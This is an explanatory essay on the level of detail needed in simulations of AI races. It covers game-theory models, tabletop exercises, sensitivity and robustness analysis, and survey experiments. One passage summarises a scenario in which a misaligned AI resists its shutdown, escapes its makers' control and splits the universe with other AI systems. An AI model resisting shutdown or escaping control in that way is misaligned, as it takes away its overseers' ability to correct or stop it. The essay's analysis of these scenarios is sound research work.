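# How Much Realism a Simulation of an AI Race Needs

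## What a simulated AI race contains, and when a detail matters

An AI race is a competition to develop advanced AI in which being ahead of rivals is valuable in itself. Companies race for customers and investment, and states for economic and military advantage. People usually worry that a competitor under pressure will cut back on safety to keep its place. Nobody can run the real race twice under different rules, so researchers simulate it with equations, computer programs, laboratory games and role-plays. All of these simulations leave out most of the world. Only some of the omissions affect the result, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones will.

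In one tabletop exercise, the imagined world held thousands or millions of AI agents with different goals, but play mostly followed a handful of factions among them, because the five largest held something like 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. One participant thought afterwards that the AI systems in the hands of the general public had not changed the outcome much, but might have if governments had paused development. Focusing on a few factions therefore seems to have done no harm in this game, but could have in a game that went differently.

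### Kinds of simulation

The most compact kind of simulated race is a game solved on paper. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each free to skimp on precautions, and works out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. A calibrated model adds numbers to a game like this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies, takes the race's length and level of danger from a published scenario, and calculates how fast the companies would go with and without a common rule on speed.

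Evolutionary simulations don't assume that competitors calculate their best move. A program lets a population of simple strategies play against each other and copies the ones that earn the most. The mix of strategies eventually settles or keeps cycling. Experimenters have also had people play race games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players are matched in random pairs, and each runs a company. Each round, they develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever has made the most steps at the end wins.

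*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a race of this type in groups of two to five, and compares their moves with an evolutionary benchmark and with human data. Using language models adds a difficulty, because a model can make a legal move without understanding the game. The tests found that a model can recall the rules well but still be poor at tracking the state of play and calculating expected payoffs.

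In a tabletop exercise, people play roles such as a president or the head of a laboratory, and a facilitator decides what follows from their actions by rule, dice or judgement, which is called adjudication. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes one such game after two years of development and more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each.

### The parts of a simulated race

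All of these have to answer the same questions, and they answer them very differently.

Simulations of an AI race differ in who competes and what they want. Gan's has three identical companies, each maximising the value of its final stake, and revenue earned along the way does not count. One version of Avin and colleagues' simulation has eight players, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. A chief executive can therefore fall out with the head of the company's own AI laboratory, whereas Gan's model has no conflict within a company. In the exercise Adler recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, one man plays the entire AI safety ecosystem and Adler plays the AI, with values set by a roll of the dice. The AI is a competitor in that exercise, but in Gan's model it has no aims, and the danger from it appears only as a monthly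 rate of catastrophe.

A simulation also has to set what the competitors know about each other. In the experiment with people, both players see the same information on their screens, whereas Avin and colleagues let players act in private and do research in secret. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals raises the danger, even though more openness sounds safer. A designer who gives everyone full information for convenience may therefore change how dangerous the simulated race is.

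A simulation can reduce the trade-off between speed and safety to a choice between two settings, safe and unsafe, as the experiment with people does. In Gan's model, the trade-off comes from computing power, since chips used for research on more capable systems are not available for safety research or for customers. Danger in that model comes both from having a system of a given capability in use and from moving up to a stronger one, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both dangers. If companies slow down, they have more of this knowledge when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger at that level, an effect that a choice between two settings cannot show.

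Simulations also differ in how they make progress accelerate. Gan makes research ten times as productive at the end of the race as at the start, for the same computing power, and doubles computing power every six months. As a result, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Avin and colleagues use a technology tree, in which one advance unlocks the next, and players roll one die for each unit of talent they commit. Adler's exercise takes its pace from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, and each half-hour round represents a few months.

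The simulations differ in how the winner is decided and in who bears a catastrophe. In the experiment with people, the player who takes the most steps wins. In Gan's model, a company with a year's lead over a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival, so a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company that moves fast risks losing its own final reward. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one company destroys the stakes of all three. Each company therefore has a reason to go faster than the group would like, because the others bear part of the danger it adds. The companies' calculations leave out harm to everybody outside the industry.

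Finally, the designer has to decide when the simulation starts and stops. Gan starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and stops when it surpasses human scientists in every field, a period he calls the takeoff. This stopping rule relies on a large assumption, that the danger ends there. Avin and colleagues' game covers 4 to 16 years in turns of one or two years. The experiment with people lasts at least 5 rounds and 10 on average, and the uncertain ending makes it harder for players to save a reckless move for the final round.

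### When an omission leaves the outcome as it was

An abstraction omits a feature of the world from a model or replaces it with something simpler. The outcome measure is the result the simulation is run to find, such as who wins, the probability of catastrophe, or which policy does best. An abstraction is outcome-neutral if a stated outcome measure stays the same for every plausible value of the omitted or simplified feature.

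Let *Y*(*p*, *z*) be the outcome under policy *p* when the omitted factor has the value *z*. The simulation fixes *z* at a convenient value *z*₀, often zero. The abstraction is neutral for *Y* over a range *Z* if *Y*(*p*, *z*) = *Y*(*p*, *z*₀) for every policy and every *z* in *Z*. Probabilities will rarely be exactly equal, so in practice the definition also needs a tolerance for small differences. If the outcome measure is only the ranking of the policies, the condition is much weaker, because the values of *Y* can change by any amount as long as they stay in the same order.

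An invented example shows how much these conditions can differ. Suppose a government is choosing between outside audits of AI companies and a limit on their speed, and its simulation leaves out the theft of AI models by a foreign rival. The entries are probabilities of catastrophe.

| Policy | No theft | One theft a year | One theft a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 40% | 50% | 60% |
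| Speed limit | 20% | 42% | 65% |

A simulation without theft produces the first column. If the true rate is at most one theft a year, leaving theft out doesn't change the ranking, because the speed limit stays ahead. But theft within that range can more than double the probability of catastrophe under the speed limit and shrink the limit's advantage from 20 percentage points to 8, which matters to a government that has to pay for the limit. With monthly thefts the ranking reverses, because the limit slows only the companies that obey it, while the thief carries on with what it stole.

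So nobody can say whether theft matters until someone names the outcome measure and the range. This is awkwardly circular, because filling in the later columns requires modelling theft at least once, however crudely.

Gan's model is a real example of the same pattern. He runs it with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe for companies racing at full speed, and again with 25 percent. A common rule on speed lowers the probability to 5.8 percent in the first run and 3.8 percent in the second, so the rule is safer than racing in both. But the explanation of the race changes with the assumed danger. Gan attributes the gap between racing and the common rule partly to the contest for the prize and partly to each company ignoring the danger it imposes on the others. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the first run and 44 percent in the second, averaged over the two orders in which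 he can remove the causes. A rough estimate of the danger is therefore enough to tell whether a common rule is safer, at least between these two values, but explaining what drives the race requires a more accurate one.

Below a full-speed probability of about 11.8 percent, companies in the model never choose the speed at which Gan assumes they race, however strong the contest. The surveys of AI researchers he cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that his figure should be higher than general estimates because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, which seems fair. But a reader who thinks the danger is as low as the survey medians even in a full-speed takeoff cannot simply apply his results.

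### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

The 75 percent in Gan's model is a parameter, a number he can change without changing the rest of the model. So are the 18 months his race lasts and the six months computing power takes to double. A structural assumption concerns the form of the model, including who can move, what they know, and how winning works. For example, Gan's companies each pick one research share and keep it for the whole race, so no change to the parameters will let them speed up when they see a rival pull ahead.

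The difference matters because each kind of error takes a different method to find. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs, can expose a bad number but can miss a bad structure. Finding a bad structure takes a second model built on other assumptions, which is the idea of robustness analysis.

In Gan's model, with up to four companies, the way danger is assigned affects whether each company races harder as rivals join, but not whether total risk rises. His main version divides the industry's danger by the number of companies, so an extra company adds no danger if all go at the same speed. Each company then races harder as rivals join, putting 11 percent of its computing power into capability research when there are two companies, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. In a second version, every company brings its own fixed amount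 of danger. The pressure from the contest then peaks at three companies and falls beyond that, so a fourth need not make the others race harder. Total risk still rises in both versions as the number of companies goes from two to four. A fifth company adds risk only in the second version, because in the main one four companies are already racing as hard as the model allows.

Changing a number in a model can sometimes change its structure. Setting the strength of Gan's contest to zero turns the prize into a lottery that ignores who arrives first, which is a different game. But this works only for parts the modeller has already included, so no setting can add a competitor that the model leaves out.

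Written scenarios also have structure. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks *AI 2027* with two main changes. The leading American company now has two rivals only a month behind it, and its most capable AI, which has goals at odds with those of its makers, fights its shutdown instead of accepting it. In the original's milder ending, the company switches the system off. In the new version, the AI escapes and ends up dividing the universe with two other AI systems, with a quarter left for the one that serves humans. This suggests that the original ending depended heavily on both of the assumptions that were changed. The comparison is weaker evidence than a model run, however, because one author's judgement connects each step to the next, and he also changed several smaller things, including how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals.

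He deliberately kept the calendar fixed because he thinks much the same events could unfold in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of the takeoff matters more than its date. He may be right about how the AI systems would behave, but elections and chip factory openings have their own schedules, and the scenario does not test what happens if they fall at a different point in the takeoff.

### What the simulation is for

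Prediction requires more realism than any other use. If a simulation is meant to estimate the probability of catastrophe or the year in which a company wins, any omission that changes the estimate is a flaw. Leaving out the interaction between people may be one of the serious omissions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts who tried to imagine themselves in another party's position predicted decisions in conflicts badly, while groups who played the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the real decisions.

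Comparing policies is easier, because an error that affects all the policies equally doesn't change their ranking. The errors to look for are those that affect some policies more than others, like the thefts in the invented table, which undermine a speed limit more than they undermine audits.

A simulation meant for exploration can include more unlikely events, because its aim is to find possibilities that nobody had considered. Avin and colleagues want about one action in ten to be one that the player gives a 10 percent chance of being taken. A scenario can also explore a future that its writers want. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The test of that degree of cooperation is therefore whether governments could achieve it, whereas in a forecast it would be the assumption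 most in need of defence.

Simulations used for training need different details to be right. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members facing a simulated emergency. Such an exercise can be badly wrong about how likely the emergency is and still be useful practice. An error about who has the authority to act, or how soon reliable information would reach them, would do more damage because the officials would be rehearsing the wrong thing.

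Using one simulation for two purposes causes problems when its omissions are acceptable for only one of them. Avin and colleagues intend their game both for training and for exploring possible futures. They compress its timeline partly to make the game more engaging and partly because decision-makers most need to prepare for fast change. Neither reason makes fast change more likely. They list the compressed timeline among the game's limitations and stress it to players in every debrief.

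## General arguments and tests on how much detail a model needs

Economists, ecologists and social scientists were arguing about how realistic models need to be long before anyone simulated an AI race. Some start with a simple model and add detail, while others start with a detailed model and simplify it. They haven't settled which approach is better, but researchers have found ways to test whether a particular detail matters.

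### Starting simple

The best-known defence of unrealistic models is an essay by the economist Milton Friedman, *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts rather than by how realistic its assumptions are, because no theory's assumptions are fully realistic. In one of his examples, an observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he solves the equations of mechanics, although he doesn't. Companies may likewise behave as if they had calculated how to maximise profit, because those that don't tend to go bankrupt. A game-theoretic model of an AI race that treats a whole company as one calculating player needs a similar defence.

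Friedman did not excuse every false assumption, and he thought a theory should state where it applies. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum ignores air resistance, which is safe for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

Physicists found those limits by experimenting with falling objects. Nobody can run such experiments on a race to superhuman AI, which makes Friedman's advice hard to follow here. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Why Look under the Hood?* (1992), compared Friedman to someone who thinks a test drive is enough to judge a used car. A buyer who wants to know how the car will perform on other roads should also look at the engine. Almost all the conditions in a simulated AI race are untested, so the realism of its assumptions is a large part of the evidence for its predictions.

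Simple models are also easier to understand and test, which matters even when they don't predict better. Agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow rules and react to each other, often produce results that their makers did not expect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), recommended the rule "keep it simple, stupid", or KISS, because a researcher who gets a surprising result needs to understand everything that went into it. *Unlocking complexity*, a paper on the FLORES family of land-use models, adds that complicated models are hard to test, debug and calibrate, so people rarely trust them enough to use them in decisions. Each feature that can be switched on or off doubles the number of versions to check, so a race model with ten such features has 1,024 versions, and one with twenty has more than a million.

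### Starting from a description

Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *From KISS to KIDS*, proposed reversing the KISS approach, in which a modeller starts with a simple model and adds a complication only when that model fails. Under the slogan "Keep it Descriptive, Stupid", the modeller starts with the version that corresponds most directly to the thing being modelled, using all the evidence available, including anecdotes and expert opinion. The modeller simplifies later, and only where the model and the evidence justify it.

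The two approaches can produce different models. Suppose a model without governments fits three years of competition between AI companies. A KISS modeller would have no reason to add governments. But if governments did not intervene during those three years and are about to, the good fit is not evidence that the model will fit the next three. A KIDS modeller would have included governments from the start and could test what happens when they are removed.

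A descriptive model, however, fills up with mechanisms whose strength nobody has measured. Removing one requires evidence that it has no effect, and for an AI race that evidence is often missing too. Of the simulations described so far, Gan's simulation of three identical companies is close to the KISS end. Avin and colleagues' role-play is closer to the descriptive end, because its players bring in their own knowledge of how governments and companies behave.

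Both approaches assume that the modeller will end up with something a person can understand. Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, doubts that this is always possible. For some phenomena, every adequate model may be too complicated to understand completely, so there may be no "sweet spot" of the kind modellers tend to hope for, where a model is just simple enough to analyse and just good enough to be useful. "Layering" means using further models to understand the complicated one. For example, a researcher could run a detailed race exercise many times and then fit a small game to what the players did. The game would be easy to check by running the exercise again. It would explain the exercise, but it would not make it any clearer whether the exercise resembles a real race.

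### When several models agree

The biologist Richard Levins thought some of this conflict was unavoidable. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he argued that a modeller cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A general model applies to many systems, a realistic one represents the causes at work, and a precise one gives exact predictions. A fisheries scientist can give up generality and model one fishery closely with measured numbers. Someone trained in physics might give up realism and write simple equations that apply to any predator and prey and have exact solutions. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

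Simple models are not necessarily general, however. Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013) describe an old distinction in ecology between "strategic" models, kept as simple as possible to reveal general explanations, and "tactical" models, which add detail to predict a specific system. They dispute the idea that simple models are the main route to general knowledge. A model that fits no actual ecosystem well is not general. Similarly, a race model with unnamed players may not describe any race that companies or states could actually have.

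Since all models are wrong in some way, Levins also suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If the models still reached the same result, he called it a robust theorem and thought it more likely to reflect the world than the models' simplifications. He summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three models with different mathematics to derive the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions.

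In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement among models as evidence for their shared conclusion. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply is also true, and their agreement adds nothing. If all of them are false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence, since they may agree only because they share a false assumption. Ten race models, for example, could agree only because they all award a single prize to a single winner. Orzack and Sober also questioned the three-way trade-off between realism, generality and precision. Adding a limit on population growth to an equation can make it both more realistic and more general, since the old equation is the special case with no limit, and its predictions need not become less precise.

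Michael Weisberg's reply, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), was that agreement is only the first step. The modeller then has to find what the agreeing models have in common, work out whether that common part produces the result, and look for conditions under which the result fails. His main example comes from the mathematician Vito Volterra, who wanted to explain why predators made up a larger share of the fish caught in the Adriatic when fishing declined during the First World War. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

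d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *a* the rate at which predators catch them, *b* the number of new predators per prey eaten, and *m* the death rate of predators. Both populations are steady when *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*), so there are *br*/*m* predators for every prey. Fishing kills both kinds of fish, so it lowers *r* and raises *m*, both of which reduce the predators' share. When fishing declines, their share rises again.

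Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman, in *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), found the same effect after adding a limit on prey growth, and again in a program that simulated individual animals. The versions share the assumption that predators need prey to multiply and prey die from predation. This partly answers Orzack and Sober, because biologists can use the agreement between models to identify which assumption produces the result, then check whether it holds in a particular sea.

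Philosophers still disagree about how much robustness analysis proves. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), point out that economists make many assumptions only to make the equations solvable, and that replacing these assumptions with others shows whether a result depended on them. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova reply in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that families of models usually still share idealisations that nobody has varied. They think the method is good for discovering possible causes but poor at confirming them. On that view, a second race model is much more useful if it drops an assumption that the first shares with all the others, such as the single prize, than if it changes the shape of a cost curve.

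### Varying the inputs

Modellers usually test a detail by varying it while holding everything else at a standard value. This misses inputs that work only in combination. For example, a legal limit on the size of AI training runs and inspectors to enforce it may each achieve nothing without the other. A modeller who starts with neither and tries them one at a time will conclude that both are useless.

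A simple example is *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂, where the two inputs are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If both start at the midpoint, 0, changing only one of them leaves *Y* at 0, even though *Y* can take any value from −1 to 1 when both change.

The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a way of dividing up the variance of an output among the inputs that cause it, and modellers now use two indices based on his work. The first-order index of an input *X*ᵢ is

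*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*).

To find it, fix *X*ᵢ at some value, average *Y* over all the other inputs, and see how much this average varies as *X*ᵢ changes. The total index is

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*),

where *X*₋ᵢ stands for every input except *X*ᵢ. This time, fix all the others, see how much *Y* still varies because of *X*ᵢ, and average that over the possible values of the others. The total index includes everything *X*ᵢ does in combination, and the first-order index includes only what it does on average by itself.

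In the product example, fixing *X*₁ makes the average of *Y* equal to *X*₁ times the average of *X*₂, which is 0 whatever *X*₁ is. That average therefore has no variance, and *S*₁ = 0. The total index is calculated by fixing *X*₂ instead. An input spread evenly from −1 to 1 has a variance of 1/3, so *Y* then has a variance of *X*₂²/3, which averages 1/9 over the values of *X*₂. The overall variance of *Y* is also 1/9, so *T*₁ = 1. The same holds for *X*₂. Someone who looked only at the first-order indices would discard both inputs, although together they determine *Y* completely.

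Replacing an input with a constant is justified only if its total index is close to zero, and only for the range tested. If both inputs run from 0 to 1 instead, each first-order index rises from 0 to 3/7 and each total index falls from 1 to 4/7, although the formula is the same. Modellers of an AI race often have to guess these ranges. Their inputs may also depend on each other, as the number of competitors depends on the supply of chips, and then the indices no longer divide the variance cleanly among the inputs and their interactions.

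Testing one input at a time also explores very few of the possible settings when there are many inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni, 2010) shows this with geometry. With ten inputs, the possible settings form a ten-dimensional cube. A modeller who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills only about 0.25 percent of it.

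A full analysis takes many runs, though. A common method needs *N*(*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is the sample size, so 20 inputs and a sample of 1,000 take 22,000 runs. That is practical for a set of equations but not for a role-play like Avin and colleagues', with its 30-odd events, so exercise designers can test only the few details that seem most likely to matter.

A modeller comparing two policies should analyse the difference between their outcomes, so that any input affecting both equally cancels out. Even an input with a small sensitivity index can reverse the ranking if the two policies are nearly level, so the modeller also has to check whether the difference ever changes sign.

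### Building the same model twice

Varying the inputs cannot reveal a mistake in the program, or a choice its author made without noticing. One way to find these is to have a second team build the model. Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen tried something close to this in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), and compared it to docking two spacecraft. They took Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, in which people on a grid copy traits from neighbours who already resemble them, and reproduced it inside Sugarscape, a much larger simulation that Epstein and Axtell had built for other purposes.

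Agreement between two models can be judged by three standards. The strictest is identical numbers, which is too much to expect if both models involve chance. The next is statistically indistinguishable distributions of results. The loosest is agreement only on relationships, for example that a larger population leads to fewer surviving cultures. For a simulated AI race, agreement on relationships may be enough if the aim is to rank policies, but estimating the probability of catastrophe requires the distributions to match.

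Programming choices that seem minor can change a simulation's results. In *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003), Bruce Edmonds and David Hales rebuilt a published simulation of how cooperation evolves among agents that help others like themselves. They programmed it twice, independently, and could not reproduce the published results from the description alone. They traced the discrepancy to what the program did when two agents had equal scores. Evolutionary simulations of an AI race also need a tie-breaking rule, which few readers would count as an assumption about cooperation.

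### Experiments that add and remove detail

When people are part of the simulation, a detail can also change the result by changing how they interpret the situation. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues tested this in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*. They repeated three well-known survey experiments in which Americans read a short political scenario, or vignette, and gave their opinion. In each original experiment, the researchers varied one fact, the treatment, between groups of respondents to measure its effect. The new versions kept the treatment and also varied the details around it.

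| Scenario | Treatment | Details varied | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration reform | Endorsed by a politician from the respondent's party, by one from the other party, or by nobody | Endorser is Donald Trump or Joe Biden, a little-known senator, or an invented politician | 4,039 |
| Trade deal | Which country gains more jobs, or whether the other country loses them | No added text, neutral filler, or added text that bears on the choice | 4,491 |
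| Strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory | Conventional weapons have a 45 or 90 percent chance of success, nuclear weapons 90 percent | Country is unnamed, invented, Syria or Bolivia; long or short text | 4,462 |

In all three experiments, Brutger and colleagues also varied whether the text described the situation as hypothetical. Neither this nor the country's name in the nuclear scenario made a detectable difference, even though Bolivia is an unlikely place for an Al Qaeda laboratory. An endorsement by Trump or Biden had a stronger effect than one by an invented politician, but an endorsement by a little-known senator did not. Brutger and colleagues suggest that people learn more about a policy from an endorser they already have firm views about.

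Adding context weakened the treatment effects. In the nuclear scenario, the long version reduced the effect of telling people that nuclear weapons would work better. In the trade scenario, text on topics such as the trade deficit significantly reduced the effect of who gained the jobs, but filler on topics such as a commission to advise businesses on the deal did not. When the two kinds of text were pooled, the reduction fell just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* < 0.08). No addition reversed the direction of an effect. The article plots standardised effect sizes but doesn't print the numbers, so readers can be surer of the direction of these changes than of their size.

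The probable reason is forgetting, since respondents who read more text were worse at recalling the treatment afterwards. When someone reads only two facts and one is the treatment, it stands out more than it would in real life. Brutger and colleagues therefore recommend sparse scenarios for testing whether an effect exists, and fuller ones for judging how much it matters relative to other factors.

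The findings of no difference are less solid than they look. Power simulations for the nuclear scenario indicate that the comparisons, with about 1,000 people each, could reliably detect a country name that halved the treatment's effect, but could easily miss one that reduced it by a quarter. *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022), a book on the same project, reports the same broad pattern from a larger set of experiments. Brutger and colleagues list seven, including new ones about a protest and the World Health Organization.

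These results carry over best to how a designer describes a game to its players. They suggest that naming the companies in a laboratory game may not matter much, unless the names are ones players feel strongly about, such as those of real AI companies or their chief executives. They also suggest that an important rule can lose its effect in a thirty-page briefing. The briefing's length may matter less in a game of many rounds, since players keep encountering the rule.

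Surveys are a poor guide to details that change the game. A survey respondent answers alone, and nobody reacts to the answer. In a race, a detail that makes one company slightly bolder can make its rivals bolder too, which gives the first company a reason to go further. A detail that has a small effect on one decision can therefore have a large effect on the outcome. It can also have no effect on the outcome if competition would have pushed every company to the same speed anyway. Adding a third competitor or a secret research programme also changes what players can do and know.

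Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, come closer to testing a strategic game. They asked whether countries are more likely to use nuclear weapons if their arsenals include "tailored" ones, such as low-yield warheads or weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. They used a survey and SIGNAL, an online wargame for three players. In 209 games, two players had only high-yield nuclear weapons, and in 216 they had tailored ones as well. The third player never had nuclear weapons. The game lasted five rounds and rewarded players for building infrastructure, gathering resources and keeping territory. Players could bluff, form alliances and break them.

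In the survey, tailored weapons made escalation more likely, but this tendency was weaker in the wargame. In both, people used low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones. So the choice between a survey and a wargame seems to matter more for whether a conflict escalates than for which nuclear weapon people pick.

It is hard to tell why the tendency weakened, because the game added responsive opponents, scores, negotiation, non-nuclear alternatives and time to learn all at once. Reddie and Goldblum found a statistically significant effect only in the survey, but the weaker effect in 425 games does not prove that the effect was absent there. The game's greater detail also does not make its result correct, since the players were volunteers and online workers using an invented map, with no real cities at stake.

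A better comparison would change fewer things at once. A presentation by Lakkaraju and Reddie describes four formats of SIGNAL: the online game, a board game, a tabletop exercise and the survey. The online and board games both have highly structured scenarios, but board game players can talk freely across the table, so comparing the two comes fairly close to isolating the effect of conversation. The tabletop exercise also replaces the rules with a control team that decides what happens, and it lets players explore the scenario more freely. If it ended differently from the online game, the cause could be the conversation, the looser scenario or the control team's judgement.

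## Game theory: assumptions that change the predicted risk

Anyone can change one assumption in a small game-theory model of an AI race, solve it again and compare the results. This makes small models useful for finding assumptions that can change the predicted risk, even for readers who don't believe the numbers. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model is small enough to solve by hand, and each later model in this section changes something in it.

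### A race solved by hand

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

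The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so with μ = 0.6, even the least capable team can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions if the other team takes them all.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

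- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The number of teams doesn't affect this, because with more teams a given team is less likely to be near the top, but if it is near the top it has more rivals close by, and the two effects cancel out. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth ε*se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and now it wins with ε less safety. This costs it ε/*n*.

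In equilibrium the gain must equal the loss, so ε*se*/μ = ε/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1, which matches the formula in the paper.

With μ = 0.6 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.12, and the risk is 88 percent. The two teams would both be better off if they could agree on complete safety, since each would then succeed 50 percent of the time instead of 15 percent.

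With *e* = 0.1, the formula gives 3 for two teams and 1.2 for five. Both are above the maximum of 1, so every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. The risk stays at zero for any number of teams from two to six, but a seventh team would raise it to 14 percent.

Now suppose there are two teams, and each knows both teams' capabilities. Call the leader's advantage Δ and its safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that keeps it in front, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. This also agrees with the paper. If *e* is below 1, the game has other equilibria, in which the follower forces the leader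 to be less safe by taking a risk that the follower would regret if it won. Armstrong and colleagues leave these out.

The gap between two random numbers from 0 to μ averages μ/3, or 0.2 if μ = 0.6. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety therefore averages 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent, compared with 70 percent when the teams knew nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability *x*. It then chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 0.6, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

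| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 70% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 80% | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| Everyone's | 80% | 90% | 16% | 33% |

A simulation can leave out the number of teams at low enmity if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and leaving it out matters little if each team knows only its own. It needs the number if capabilities are public, because five teams then face twice the risk of two. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without falling behind.

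Information matters more when enmity is low. The risk reaches 64 percent even among teams that hardly mind losing, because risk-taking builds up from the least capable team. A team that knows it has almost no capability would hardly ever win safely, so it loses little by cutting safety. A slightly more capable team then has to cut safety nearly as much to stay ahead, and so on up the scale. Even a friendly team would rather win with a mediocre safety level than let a more reckless rival win.

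More teams can also make the race safer. If capability matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the formulas give a risk of 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. The reduction is small because the risk is already low in the cases where adding teams reduces it.

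### Firms that can respond to each other

In this model each team chooses once, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) two firms can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold.

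Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, equal progress by both firms raises both their profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold move along with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Which strategy is an equilibrium depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, *h*. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual rate, which may rise.

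| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

If both firms race instead of pacing, they gain an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time, and each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger is smaller than that, racing is worth more than pacing, and no agreement to pace will last.

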